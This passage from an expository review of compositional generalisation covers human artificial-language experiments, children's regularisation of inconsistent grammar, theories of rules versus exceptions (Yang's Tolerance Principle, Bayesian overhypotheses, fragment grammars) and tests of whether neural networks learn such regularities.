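Lake and colleagues then asked another 30 adults to guess what seven instructions meant without seeing any examples. The instructions used five new words and included "fep", "fep fep" and "fep wif". One person was excluded for using an outside aid, and Lake and Baroni also analysed the remaining 29 sets of answers in 2023.

Eighteen people (62.1%) used exactly one circle for each word, a bias that Lake and colleagues call one-to-one. Twenty-three (79.3%) kept the circles in the order of the words, which they call iconic concatenation. Twenty-seven (93.1%) gave each instruction a different answer, in line with mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings. Seventeen people did all three. If one of them used a red circle for "fep" and a blue circle for "wif", they answered "fep fep" with two red circles and "fep wif" with a red circle followed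 by a blue one.

The 23 adults who kept to the order of the words also gave each word the same circle or circles wherever it occurred. So about four in five adults assumed that the words were systematic before they had any evidence. This result comes closest of all to a direct measurement of the bias that Goodwin and colleagues wanted machines to have.

Mutual exclusivity was already known from research on children. A child who sees a ball and a spatula, and knows only the word "ball", will usually hand over the spatula when asked for "the zup". In a further experiment, Lake and colleagues measured how strongly adults follow this bias. They told 22 people (after exclusions) that "dax" was red and asked what "zup" was, with only red and blue circles to choose from. Eighteen answered with a single blue circle. People followed the bias less often when one or two examples contradicted it, or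 when there were six colours to choose from instead of two. Lake and colleagues conjecture that with five unnamed colours, mutual exclusivity hardly narrows the options, so participants may conclude that the experimenter doesn't expect them to use it.

The biases can also conflict. In three trials, every available colour already had a name, so a new word had to either share a colour with an old one or stand for something more complicated than a single circle. The answers split evenly between these two options.

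Learners need some biases to generalise from a few examples. The one-to-one bias suits words that name things, but it misleads people about words that act on other words. Most of the errors that Lake and colleagues could classify arose in this way. English also has both kinds of word, with "dog" naming a thing and "twice" and "not" acting on other words.

### When a constant rule has changing effects

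People also seem able to learn rules whose effect depends on what they are applied to, just as "good" has one meaning but affects "knife" and "teacher" differently. In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024) had 117 adults play a game about a car factory. Each participant learnt what three machines did by watching nine cars go through each one. A machine might add an oval window to any car without a window, or paint an existing window green, and it left unsuitable cars unchanged. Participants then had to predict how a car would look after going through two machines in a row, which they had never seen happen.

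The order of the machines matters. If the first machine adds a window and the second paints windows, the car ends up with a painted window. In the reverse order, a car without a window goes through the painting machine unchanged and ends up with an unpainted one. Removing a window first also leaves the painting machine with nothing to paint. People got 95.4% of predictions right for single machines and 86.8% for pairs. Linguists had suggested that people would find some of these interactions easier than others, such as those in which both rules apply. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable difference, with accuracy between 85.8% and 88.8% for all four types. The most common errors were applying only one of the machines and applying both in the wrong order.

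Zhou and colleagues invited only people who had scored over 90% on a preliminary quiz about the game. Still, the result shows that adults can hold a rule constant while tracking a context that changes what the rule does.

### What helps and what hinders

People generalise much better from some sets of examples than from others. *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) describes a game in which players had to drag a pirate to a hidden spot on the screen, using a coloured shape as a clue. In one version, the colour gave the horizontal position and the shape gave the vertical one, or the reverse. Five colours and five shapes made 25 clues. Players learnt nine of them with feedback and had to work out the other sixteen.

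For one group of players, the nine clues were one shape in all five colours and one colour in all five shapes, so only one feature changed at a time. For the other group, colour and shape changed together. Dekker and colleagues counted a player as a generaliser if a model of correct answers, allowing for some imprecision, fitted their later responses to the untaught clues better than a model of random answers. By this standard, 47 of 64 players in the first group generalised, compared with 21 of 61 in the second.

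The two groups had learnt different clues, which might have explained the gap. In a second experiment, everybody learnt the same clues, covering one row and one column of the grid. Some players finished one line before starting the other, and 47 of 58 generalised. The rest got the clues in a random order, and 36 of 60 generalised. Both advantages were smaller in another version of the game, which used distance from the centre and angle instead of a grid. All these counts exclude players who never mastered the clues they were taught.

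Dekker and colleagues think separate lessons let people attend to one feature at a time and learn a rule for each, which they can then combine. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers a related account based on neural networks. On this account, grouped examples help a learner infer a rule from what it has just seen, without lasting changes to its connections. When there is no rule to find, the learner has to rely on slow changes to those connections, and mixed examples work better.

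The order in which people learn the parts of a rule also matters. In the experiments reported in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, adults had to discover a rule that multiplied a quantity by the number of stripes on an object and then subtracted the number of its spots. Those who learnt about the multiplication first and the full rule second gave answers that matched the rule 44.7% of the time. Those who had the same lessons in reverse order did so 22.6% of the time. The first group could reuse the multiplication they had already learnt when working out the full rule.

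Even a careful explanation may not be enough for people to generalise a rule. Nam and McClelland (2021), in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, taught a Sudoku technique to 271 adults who had little or no experience of the puzzle. In Sudoku, each row, column and small box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. The technique is to find a digit that can go in only one cell of a row or column. A tutorial walked participants through a single example without stating a general principle. They then practised on 25 puzzles, with unlimited time and attempts, and received a specific explanation of every mistake.

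Only 88 of the 271 participants learnt to solve the puzzles consistently by the end of the practice. Those who did could immediately apply the technique to digits that had never played the same role before. They could also apply it to columns after practising only on rows, and to other cells, although they performed worse after some of these changes. They tended to improve in sudden steps, reaching mastery within about ten puzzles, which looks more like discovering a rule than gradually strengthening a habit. Most could describe a valid strategy afterwards. People with more education, especially in school mathematics, were more likely to succeed. People who are good at such puzzles may simply have taken more mathematics, but the correlation fits Nam and McClelland's proposal that people slowly learn how to learn from explanations.

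### Children and infants

Young children can also carry a new word's meaning over to a new phrase. *Origins of numbers*, a review, describes an experiment in which children aged four to six heard phrases such as "one gobi house" together with a set of three. When they later came across "two gobi" with another noun, they took it to mean six. They had given "gobi" a constant meaning, a group of three, and multiplied it by two.

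In *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, Piantadosi and Aslin (2016) tested 21 children of about three and a half to four and a half on a task that didn't rely on new words. A cartoon car had red or blue dots or stars on it. Driving behind a screen could change the colour or the pattern, and the children learnt what each screen did. Then the car went behind two screens in a row, and the children had to choose its final appearance from four pictures, without being told whether they were right.

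The children chose correctly about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In some trials, the screens changed different features. For example, a car with red dots passed a screen that changed red to blue and then one that changed dots to stars. A child who applied only one change would always be wrong on these trials, but accuracy was still 50% or 55%, depending on the order. Accuracy fell to chance when both screens changed the same feature, for instance from red to blue and back. When children made errors, they tended to get the second change right and miss the first. Piantadosi and Aslin suggest that they had trouble keeping track of the earlier step.

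Estimates of when this ability appears vary with the task. *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings* found that nearly half of kindergarteners and first graders could continue a curve that combined two patterns, such as a wave that grows taller as it repeats. It also describes another task with two transformations in a row, which required children to memorise several possible changes and which only those aged seven and a half or older could do.

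Some researchers think composition begins in infancy. In *Function composition in human infants*, Pomiechowska, Teglas and Kovacs showed 48 infants aged 15 months a tool with two handles. One handle changed the kind of object inside and the other duplicated it. From the infants' looking behaviour, the researchers concluded that 15-month-olds spontaneously combine the two functions. Dautriche (2026), in *The development of compositionality in language and thought*, argues that infants can apply a function to an input before their first birthday and begin to understand combinations of words in their second year. However, Piantadosi, Palmeri and Aslin (2018), in *Limits on composition of conceptual operations in 9-month-olds*, found that nine-month-olds had difficulty combining two changes they had seen separately.

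If the early findings hold up, people don't need fluent language to compose. But the findings don't show that infants expect a word to mean the same thing in every context. A tool that duplicates objects has no context-dependent meanings to resolve, so the study with "gobi" is the most relevant of these to systematicity.

### Are people really systematic?

*How Limited Systematicity Emerges* (O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, 2014) argues that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. It proposes that the brain has several systems, some better with exceptions and others with new combinations.

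Two of their examples come from reading. People can identify an ambiguous letter from the rest of the word, and they read "flies" differently in "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana". Both cases show that people use context, but neither case is a failure, since "flies" has two meanings.

The third example is more damaging. In the Wason selection task, people have to decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. If the rule is that only people over 21 may drink, and the cards describe customers in a bar, most people find this easy. When the rule has the same logical form but concerns something abstract, such as letters and numbers, they do much worse. If people reasoned purely from the form of "if" and "only", the subject wouldn't matter. (Part of the gap may come from interpretation, since the drinking rule says what people ought to do and the abstract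 rule says what is the case.)

The standard defence, which O'Reilly and colleagues credit to the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, rests on the difference between competence and performance. Competence is what a person can do in principle, and performance is what they manage on a given occasion. Tired or distracted people make mistakes in sums even though they still know arithmetic. Similarly, lapses in reasoning might come from limits on memory and attention and leave a fully systematic ability intact.

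O'Reilly and colleagues give two replies. The first is that symbolic AI programs built with as few such limits as possible still struggled with common sense. That counts against the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence, but it has little bearing on whether people have a systematic ability that they sometimes fail to use. The second, stronger reply is that if the ability were there all along, behind some limits on memory, people should not need years of learning to acquire it, or explicit teaching for its advanced forms, such as algebra and logic. O'Reilly and colleagues add that people get steadily worse at mental multiplication as the numbers get longer, unlike a machine that follows the same procedure. The defence can answer this last point, because pencil and paper let people multiply much longer numbers without learning anything new about multiplication, so memory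 was the obstacle.

This suggests a way to test the defence more generally. Slips should become rarer when people have more time and less to remember, and they shouldn't follow a pattern that points to a different rule. In the experiment with coloured circles, people made errors on about a fifth of the instructions even though the examples were always in view. Lake and Baroni compared two models of these errors, both of which assume that people have worked out the correct rules. One adds occasional arbitrary answers, and the other adds lapses that follow the one-to-one and ordering biases. The second predicted the human responses far better, with a log-likelihood of −357.2 against −538.8 (closer to zero is better). This favours biased lapses over random ones, but because both models assume the correct rules, the comparison can't rule out that some participants had learnt a wrong rule.

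Nam and McClelland's results are harder to explain as slips, because two-thirds of their participants failed to master the technique despite unlimited practice time. A defender could fairly say that these people never found the rule, and that those who found it applied it broadly. But an "underlying ability" that most adults don't show after a tutorial and 25 explained puzzles is almost impossible to test. The better conclusion is that people are fairly systematic with a new word once they have grasped what it does, and much less reliable at finding abstract rules. O'Reilly and colleagues partly agree, since they describe language as the one domain where systematicity develops relatively naturally.

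### What adults bring with them

Everybody who learnt "fep" and "kiki" already spoke a language and had been to school. Lake and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of English by choosing functions that no single English word easily expresses, but they only partly succeeded. Goodale and Mascarenhas label the same three functions "thrice", "surround" and "after", and "dax kiki lug" works much like "dax after lug". Some participants may have solved the task by finding the nearest English word.

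We therefore can't tell from the experiments where the three biases come from. People might be born with them, or might have learned them from a language in which most words behave consistently. Lake and Baroni lean toward practice as the explanation, and point out that children get better at learning words as they grow older. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the participants had no training on similar artificial languages before the test, and find it natural to suppose that people already think systematically. Both views could be right about adults, because decades of speaking English are also a kind of training.

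The invented languages also contained no idioms or homonyms. For example, "blicket" never did one thing after "dax" and another after "lug". The results therefore show what adults assume about a new word, but not how much evidence they would need to abandon that assumption.

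## How do people tell a rule from a set of exceptions?

Unlike the language of "fep" and "kiki", English has exceptions. A child hears "walked" and "jumped" but also "went", and has to add "-ed" to new verbs without adding it to "go". To find out how people manage this, psychologists have taught them invented languages that are only partly regular.

### Inconsistent grammar

In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) taught 40 adults a 51-word language in which a determiner, a small grammatical word like "the", could follow each noun. One group heard a determiner after every noun. The others heard one after 75%, 60% or 45% of nouns, and neither a noun's meaning nor its place in the sentence predicted whether it would have one. The rest of the grammar was regular. Over six sessions of just under half an hour each, participants watched videos of toys and heard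 a sentence about each scene. They then saw new scenes, heard the first word of a sentence about each one and completed the sentence.

The adults reproduced the inconsistency. On average, each group used determiners about as often as it had heard them. Of the 27 people who heard inconsistent input and learnt enough words to take this test, 23 used determiners variably. The other four almost always used them or almost always left them out.

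Hudson Kam and Newport then taught a 17-word version of the language, called Sillyspeak, to children aged about five to seven. Seven children heard the determiner after 60% of the nouns in their sentences. Five of them followed a fixed pattern with at most one exception. One always used the determiner, and four never did. Two of the four adults who had the same lessons also never used it, and this comparison was too small to establish a difference between children and adults. The difference was clear when Hudson Kam and Newport compared the children with the adults from the first experiment.

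Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, made the variation more complicated. Fifteen children heard the main determiner after 60% of nouns and one of two or four rival determiners, at random, after the rest. Fourteen of the children used determiners systematically afterwards, while none of the eight adults did. (The 2009 paper also gives results for the simpler languages, but the counts match those from 2005 exactly, so they almost certainly describe the same people.)

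Across the two papers, 19 of the 22 children who heard an inconsistent language made it systematic, but only eight of them did so by always using the main determiner. Another eight dropped determiners altogether. One of the remaining three used the determiner with the objects of verbs and never with their subjects, although nothing in the input suggested such a rule.

Dropping a word makes a language regular, but a child may also drop a word because they never learnt it. Two of the eight children who heard the determiner after every noun dropped it too. Still, the children who heard it 60% of the time had clearly noticed it. On average, they rated sentences with the determiner in its proper place 3.5 out of 4, compared with 2.5 for sentences without it.

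Adults also regularise if the variation becomes complicated enough. In another experiment in the 2009 paper, 60 adults heard the main determiner 60% of the time, but the number of other determiners ranged from none to sixteen. With sixteen others, each of which followed only 2.5% of nouns, adults used the main determiner almost 90% of the time. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because when Hudson Kam and Newport kept the same frequencies but tied each rare determiner to particular nouns, adults learnt the whole system fairly accurately and did not extend the common determiners to other nouns. People can apparently learn many exceptions if each one belongs to a particular word, as "went" belongs to "go", but they are more likely to regularise variation that they can't predict.

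Hudson Kam and Newport suggest that children regularise language more than adults because they have more trouble retrieving rare or inconsistent forms from memory, and so overuse the forms that come to mind easily. Alternatively, children may be born expecting grammar to be regular and lose this expectation as they grow up. The result from adults who faced sixteen competing forms favours the memory explanation, since overloading an adult's memory seems to produce childlike behaviour. Experiments without any language also support it. If one of two lights flashes 70% of the time, adults who have to predict the next flash usually pick that light about 70% of the time. This makes them right on 58% of trials, although they could reach 70% by always picking it. Young children are more likely to choose the most frequent light even more often than it flashes, and so are adults when there are three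 lights.

Regularisation also happens outside the laboratory. A deaf boy whom researchers call Simon learnt American Sign Language only from his parents, who had learnt it in their late teens and used it inconsistently. His signing was much more consistent than theirs. For vehicles, his parents most often used a handshape that is not typical of the language, and Simon used this mistaken handshape consistently. He must therefore have been regularising his parents' signing rather than picking up the correct signs from somebody else.

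According to Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024), children regularise toward the most frequent form even when it is not very frequent, as Austin, Schuler and colleagues found in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (2022). But Chen and Schuler (2022) point out that children do not always regularise variation. For example, they learn to vary between "-ing" and "-in'" in English, where the choice depends on how formal the occasion is and how fast someone is talking.

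### Verbs that keep to one construction

In 2008, Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus asked whether people also notice how consistent the words of a language are, and use this to guess how a new word will behave. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010) describe the key experiment in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*. Adults spent five days learning an invented language with five nouns and eight verbs. It had two constructions with the same meaning, so a sentence about a lion ramming a bee could be "ram lion bee" or "ram bee lion ka", where "ka" meant nothing.

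Half the learners heard a "generalist" language and half a "lexicalist" one. The "ka" construction was equally common in both languages but was distributed very differently across verbs.

| | Generalist language | Lexicalist language |
|---|---|---|
| The eight verbs | Each takes both constructions, "ka" seven times as often | Seven always take "ka" and one never does |
| Sentences with "ka" | 87.5% | 87.5% |
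| What learners did with a new verb after hearing it four times without "ka" | Mostly used it with "ka" | Mostly used it without "ka" |

Learners of the generalist language had never heard the new verb with "ka", but they used "ka" with it nearly 87.5% of the time, in line with the language as a whole. Learners of the lexicalist language went by the same four sentences and used the verb only in the construction they had heard. They had learnt how each verb behaved and how much one verb's behaviour reveals about another's.

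Verb frequency also mattered. *Rational and Flexible Adaptation of Sentence Production to Ongoing Language Experience* summarises the 2008 experiments as showing that people stuck more closely to what they had heard when a verb was common, and generalised more when it was rare. This makes sense, because four sentences are much weaker evidence than four hundred that a verb never takes "ka".

The 2008 result about new verbs was tentative because few people took part. *Higher order inference in verb argument structure acquisition*, by Wonnacott, Perfors and Tenenbaum, repeated the experiment with English nouns and a single 40-minute session. In the lexicalist language, four verbs always took "ka" and four never did, while every verb in the generalist language took both constructions. The pattern was the same for new verbs that people had heard in four sentences.

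They also asked people to use, twice each, two verbs they had never heard in a sentence. Of 13 learners of the lexicalist language, 12 used the same construction both times for each verb. Six of these 12 used a different construction for each verb. These learners could not have known which construction was right, but they expected each verb to have one. Only about half the learners of the generalist language were consistent, and they all used the plain order for both verbs, probably because people generally prefer that order.

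Perfors and colleagues mention similar findings for five- and six-year-olds, in a language where nouns, rather than verbs, differed in which particles they took. Perek and Goldberg (2017) note one limitation, which is that the constructions were synonymous. In English, "gave a pretzel to Dean" and "gave Dean a pretzel" differ slightly in meaning, because the shorter form specifically describes somebody coming to possess something. Learners of real languages can therefore use meaning as well as frequency to work out which verbs fit which construction.

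### Yang's limit on exceptions

Three mathematical theories try to explain how learners decide whether to generalise. The simplest is Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle. As Yang (2018), in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it, a rule that could apply to N items is productive, meaning that learners extend it to new items, if and only if the number of exceptions e satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N

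where ln is the natural logarithm. If there are more exceptions than this, the learner memorises the individual forms and doesn't generalise.

Yang derives the formula by comparing how long a speaker takes to find the right form with and without a rule. He assumes that speakers search through memorised forms one at a time, from the most frequent to the least, and that the second most frequent word is half as common as the first, the third one-third as common, and so on. Let H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

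1. Without a rule, the speaker searches a list of all N words. The average search takes N / H_N steps.
2. With a rule, the speaker first searches the e exceptions. If the word is an exception, this takes e / H_e steps on average. If it is not, the speaker goes through all e exceptions before applying the rule.
3. If exceptions are neither more nor less frequent than other words, a share e/N of searches will be for exceptions. The average with a rule is then (e/N)(e / H_e) + (1 − e/N)e steps.
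4. The learner adopts whichever method is faster.

For nine nouns, searching the full list takes 3.18 steps on average. A rule with four exceptions is slightly faster, at 3.08 steps. A rule with six takes 3.63, so memorising every noun is faster. Yang's formula approximates this calculation by replacing H_N with ln N. For nine nouns, it sets the limit at 4.1 exceptions, which also allows four and rules out six.

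The proportion of exceptions that a rule can have falls as the vocabulary grows, from about 46% for nine words to 22% for a hundred and 14% for a thousand. A small vocabulary therefore makes it easier to discover a rule, which might help young children. The principle counts different words, not how often they occur, so "went" is one exception however many times a child hears it. When the learner has not yet observed how some of the N words behave, a related principle requires them to have seen at least N − N/ln N words follow the pattern, which means five out of nine.

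In *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, Schuler, Yang and Newport tested the prediction with an artificial language that had nine nouns. As predicted, children formed a productive rule when four of the nouns were exceptions but not when six were. This is good evidence that the number of exceptions matters, but it hardly tests the formula. A child who followed the majority would do the same, because four is less than half of nine and six is more. A language with 20 nouns and eight exceptions would distinguish the two explanations, because most of its nouns would follow the rule but the exceptions would exceed Yang's limit of 6.7.

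The derivation's third step also relies on the assumption about frequency that Wu and colleagues' results count against. The derivation further assumes that people search memory like a list, in order, which may not be true. The linguist Hans-Olav Enger (2022) objected that a pattern's productivity doesn't depend only on how many words follow it. Yang (2023) replied that he had never thought it did, and that the principle describes how frequency interacts with the rest of the grammar. This answers the objection but makes the principle harder to test, because someone has to decide which words a rule could apply to before counting the exceptions.

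More distinctively, a rule is either productive or not under this principle. *The threshold of rule productivity in infants (2023)* explains that most theories of learning instead allow degrees of productivity. The two theories below also allow degrees.

### Inferring how uniform words are

Perfors and colleagues explain the results on "ka" with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose we draw marbles from several bags and find that some bags contain only black marbles and others only white ones. We have learnt the colour of each bag and also that bags tend to be uniform. If we then draw one black marble from a new bag, we can infer that the rest are probably black. If every earlier bag had been mixed, we could have inferred very little from one marble. Goodman called a belief such as "bags are uniform in colour" an overhypothesis, because it is a generalisation about which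 generalisations to expect.

In a language, verbs can take the place of the bags and constructions the place of the colours. Suppose two constructions, A and B, are equally common overall. Each verb has some probability of appearing in A, and the learner's beliefs about that probability before hearing the verb follow a Beta(a/2, a/2) distribution. This is equivalent to starting out as if one had already heard the verb a/2 times in each construction. After one real sighting in A, the probability that the verb appears in A again is

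P(A again) = (a/2 + 1) / (a + 1)

If a = 0.1, the learner has almost no imaginary sightings to outweigh the real one, and the probability is 1.05/1.1, or 0.95. If a = 10, it is 6/11, or 0.55, so one sighting makes little difference. The larger a is, the more the learner expects verbs to vary rather than keep to one construction.

The learner doesn't know a in advance but can infer it from other verbs. Suppose the learner hears each of eight verbs twice. The table shows how likely two outcomes are under each value of a.

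| What the eight verbs did | Probability if a = 0.1 | Probability if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight repeated their first construction | 0.69 | 0.008 |
| The first four repeated it and the other four switched | 0.0000035 | 0.0038 |

If the learner started with no preference between the two values, the first outcome makes a = 0.1 about 88 times as likely as a = 10. The second makes a = 10 about a thousand times as likely as a = 0.1. For a ninth verb heard only once, in construction A, the learner will then predict a 95% chance of hearing it in A again in the first language and a 55% chance in the second. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model because it applies the rules of probability at two or more levels, here individual verbs and verbs in general.

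The model also explains the effect of frequency. Even with a = 10, a verb that has appeared in A a hundred times in a row has a 105/110, or 95%, chance of appearing there again. A learner can therefore pick up a common exception through repetition alone, while treating a rare verb like the others.

Perfors and colleagues gave a fuller version of the model the same input as the adults in the 2008 experiment. It learnt both a (their α) and how common each construction was overall. Like the adults, the model used a new verb flexibly in the generalist language and kept it to one construction in the lexicalist language. But when the new verb appeared without "ka" in the generalist language, the model used "ka" only 60% of the time, because its built-in expectations weakly favoured verbs that take only one construction. A version that also learnt those expectations came close to the human figure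 of 87.5%.

They then tried the model on real speech. English has a puzzle of the same form. We can say "Debbie gave a pretzel to Dean" or "Debbie gave Dean a pretzel". We can also say "Jonathan confessed the truth to Doug", but not "Jonathan confessed Doug the truth". Nobody tells children this, so how do they learn that the last sentence is wrong, and not just one they haven't heard yet? Perfors and colleagues counted how often adults used each such verb in each construction when talking to a boy known as Adam. They also let the model sort verbs into classes, each with its own degree of uniformity.

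Without any corrections, the model grouped verbs into one class that took both constructions and another that took only one. It overgeneralised mostly with rare verbs, and less often as it received more speech. Children's errors follow the same two trends. But the model started with the constructions already identified, so it solves only part of the child's problem.

Classes might also help a learner with meaning, with words in place of verbs and meanings in place of constructions. A learner who has found that "all", "some" and "every" each keep one meaning could expect a new quantifier to keep one meaning after hearing it once, and still expect a new noun to have several senses. The experiments on "ka" involved word order, not meaning, so they don't show that people do this. But they make it plausible that people learn how systematic to be separately for different kinds of word.

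### Storing a word or building it

The third theory comes from Timothy O'Donnell, one of the three researchers who later set the goal of building machines with the right degree of systematicity. In *Productivity and Reuse in Language* (2015), he proposed that learners store fragments of any size. A fragment can be a whole word, such as "warmth", or a pattern with a gap, such as an adjective followed by "-ness". Learners infer which collection best explains the language they have heard. Storing a large fragment makes it quick to reuse, but every extra fragment makes the collection more complicated.

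A simplified calculation shows how this trade-off separates a productive suffix from an unproductive one. The numbers are invented, and code lengths are in bits.

1. Adding a fragment to memory costs 20 bits, once.
2. To reuse a stored word, the learner has to pick it out from the other stored words with the same suffix. With five such words, this costs log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, each time.
3. To build a word from a pattern, the learner has to pick an adjective to put in the gap. If the learner knows 1,000 adjectives, this costs about 10 bits each time.
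4. The learner prefers whichever method has the lower total cost.

Suppose a learner hears the suffixes "-th" and "-ness" 100 times each. The learner hears "-th" in five words, "warmth", "width", "depth", "length" and "truth", 20 times each, and "-ness" in 50 words, twice each.

| | Storing every word | Storing only the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "-th" | 5 × 20 + 100 × 2.3 ≈ 332 bits | 20 + 100 × 10 ≈ 1,017 bits |
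| "-ness" | 50 × 20 + 100 × 5.6 ≈ 1,564 bits | 20 + 100 × 10 ≈ 1,017 bits |

Storing the "-th" words whole and building the "-ness" words from the pattern is more efficient. The learner can therefore produce and understand "crumbliness" on first meeting it, but has no pattern for making "coldth". The two suffixes differ because "-ness" occurred with many different adjectives, each of them rarely, while "-th" occurred repeatedly with the same few. Both suffixes were equally common overall, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference.

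The learner can also mix the two methods. If "happiness" is very common, it may be worth storing both the word and the pattern that could build it. The same approach suits idioms. A learner can store "kick the bucket" as one fragment with its own meaning, perhaps with a gap for the tense, and still build "kick the ball" from its parts. Of the three theories, this one deals most directly with exceptions in the meaning of whole phrases.

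### Where the theories disagree

All three theories allow a learner to have both rules and exceptions, and they make the same predictions in many cases. The generalist and lexicalist languages, for instance, can't be used to choose between Yang's principle and the Bayesian model. In the generalist language, the rule that any verb can take either construction has no exceptions, so Yang's principle also predicts that people will extend it to new verbs. In the lexicalist language, all eight verbs break that rule, and the principle allows at most 3.8 exceptions for eight verbs, so it predicts that people won't extend the rule. The Bayesian model has the advantage of predicting how often people will use each construction, which Yang's principle doesn't.

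The accounts differ more sharply near the limit on exceptions. In a language with 20 verbs, Yang's principle predicts that learners will apply a rule to new verbs if it has six exceptions but not if it has seven. For a simple Bayesian learner that starts by treating every proportion of regular verbs as equally likely, the seventh exception would only lower the probability that the next verb is regular from 15/22 (68%) to 14/22 (64%). In a fragment grammar, the frequencies of the regular verbs would matter as well. The rule saves a lot of storage if most of them have occurred only once or twice, but learners who have heard each one hundreds of times can store all the forms whole and may not need the rule.

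The adults in the determiner experiments fit a graded theory better, since their use of determiners rose steadily with their input. The children look more like learners who either adopt a rule or don't. But Yang's principle applies to words that either follow a rule or break it, so it is hard to apply to a noun that takes a determiner 60% of the time. The Bayesian model can account for the children's behaviour if they always choose the most likely form instead of choosing each form as often as they expect it. This could even explain some of the children who dropped the determiner, because the vocabulary lessons presented nouns alone. Counting those lessons, children in the 60% group heard a determiner with only about 35% of nouns, so the bare noun was the more likely form.

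The Bayesian account has the best support for adults, because it predicts both the difference between the two languages and roughly how large it is. The evidence from children doesn't yet favour any one theory. Under all the theories, how systematic a learner should be with a new word depends on the rest of the language, so no fixed degree of systematicity would suit every language.

### Do language models learn overhypotheses?

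A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and nobody tells it how uniform words are. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether a network can work this out from such training alone. The study concerns something children learn early, which is that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. Balls are round, for example, and blocks are square. In a 2002 experiment, toddlers aged 17 months learnt names for several groups of similarly shaped objects, and over eight weeks they came to expect that new names would go with shapes too. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum explained this in 2007 with the hierarchical Bayesian model that Perfors later applied to verbs.

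Cacioli trained small transformers on sentences containing invented words, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". "Mundi" names a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. Every blicket was mundi, but blickets varied in colour and texture. Each of the other 31 nouns in the training text also had a fixed shape but varied in colour and texture. Cacioli trained 120 networks with between 3.4 and 25.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), including some on text in which the regularity was weaker or absent.

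The networks trained on the regular text always chose correctly between two shape words for a noun from the training text. For new nouns, they chose correctly 51.0% to 51.8% of the time, depending on network size, where guessing would give 50%. Cacioli concludes that the networks had memorised the individual nouns without learning that nouns go with shapes.

The result for new nouns doesn't support this conclusion, because the networks weren't trained on those nouns and had no information about their shapes. Even a child who expects every "zull" to have the same shape can't say which shape it is before seeing one, so the right score on this test is 50%.

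In a more informative test, Cacioli gave networks one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about the shape of a zull. A learner with the overhypothesis should now expect "sallo". The example improved the correct word's average rank among the network's predictions from 5.65 to 4.28, where 1 is best. But "sallo" rose almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The networks had become more likely to repeat a word they had just seen, but had not connected it with zulls in particular.

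Another result suggests that the networks had instead learnt to use the sentence frame to predict what kind of word came next. In one version of the training text, some nouns had a constant shape and others a constant texture. For nouns with a constant texture, networks chose the right word at least 98% of the time if the question included the usual sentence frame, but at most 24% of the time if it gave only the noun. The text did contain enough information to learn the regularity about nouns, since a hierarchical Bayesian model detected it in the same text.

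Even the test with one example may be too hard for reasons largely unrelated to overhypotheses. Training had never adjusted the vectors for the new nouns, so the networks represented them all almost identically. When Cacioli replaced those vectors with ones from familiar nouns, the representations became as distinct as usual. A network that can barely distinguish "zull" from another new noun can't learn something about zulls alone. Cacioli also acknowledges that such repetitive sentences may have encouraged the networks to rely on sentence frames.

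Cacioli argues that larger networks would probably fail too, because performance did not improve with size. But the largest network in the study is tiny compared with current language models, which have billions of parameters and learn from far more varied text. The study shows that small networks can learn every noun in a perfectly regular text without extending the regularity to a new noun from one example. It does not show whether large models do better, and a fair test of that would use new nouns that the model can at least tell apart.

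## Do neural networks let context change word meanings too much?

Goodwin and colleagues claim that some networks let context influence word meanings too much, based on an experiment with invented words. They trained networks on tens or hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs in which "all", "some" and "not" always had the same meanings, then tested them on sentences combining these words with nouns and verbs that were not in the training data. A systematic learner should still recognise that "all blickets wug" contradicts "some blickets don't wug", just as English speakers do with made-up words like "Jabberwocks" and "flug".

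### A language in which "all" never changes

The task was natural language inference, in which a learner reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and names the logical relation between them. Goodwin and colleagues used the seven relations of natural logic, a system that derives the relation between two sentences from the relations between their words. The relations are shown here with sentences about blickets, assuming that blickets exist.

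| Relation | What it means | Premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Each entails the other | "All blickets wug", "all blickets wug" |
| Forward entailment | Only the premise entails the other | "All blickets wug", "all red blickets wug" |
| Reverse entailment | Only the hypothesis entails the other | "All red blickets wug", "all blickets wug" |
| Negation | Exactly one is true | "All blickets wug", "some blickets don't wug" |
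| Alternation | They can't both be true but can both be false | "All blickets wug", "no blickets wug" |
| Cover | They can't both be false but can both be true | "Some blickets wug", "some blickets don't wug" |
| Independence | None of the above | "All red blickets wug", "all blue blickets wug" |

Each sentence had a quantifier, a noun and a verb, and could also have an adjective, a phrase after the noun and a "not". "All brown dogs that bark don't run" has all six parts. The words were divided into blocks of six nouns and six verbs. The nouns in a block named nested categories, such as dogs, mammals and animals, and the verbs were nested in the same way. Words from different blocks never appeared in the same pair of sentences, much as people seldom discuss lizards and screwdrivers together.

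The quantifiers, adjectives, phrases and "not" appeared in every block and always meant the same thing, so each extra block was further evidence that "all" has a constant meaning. The small training set had 20 blocks and 51,743 sentence pairs, and the large one had 185 blocks and 478,649 pairs. Another 20 blocks, with entirely new nouns and verbs, were used only for testing.

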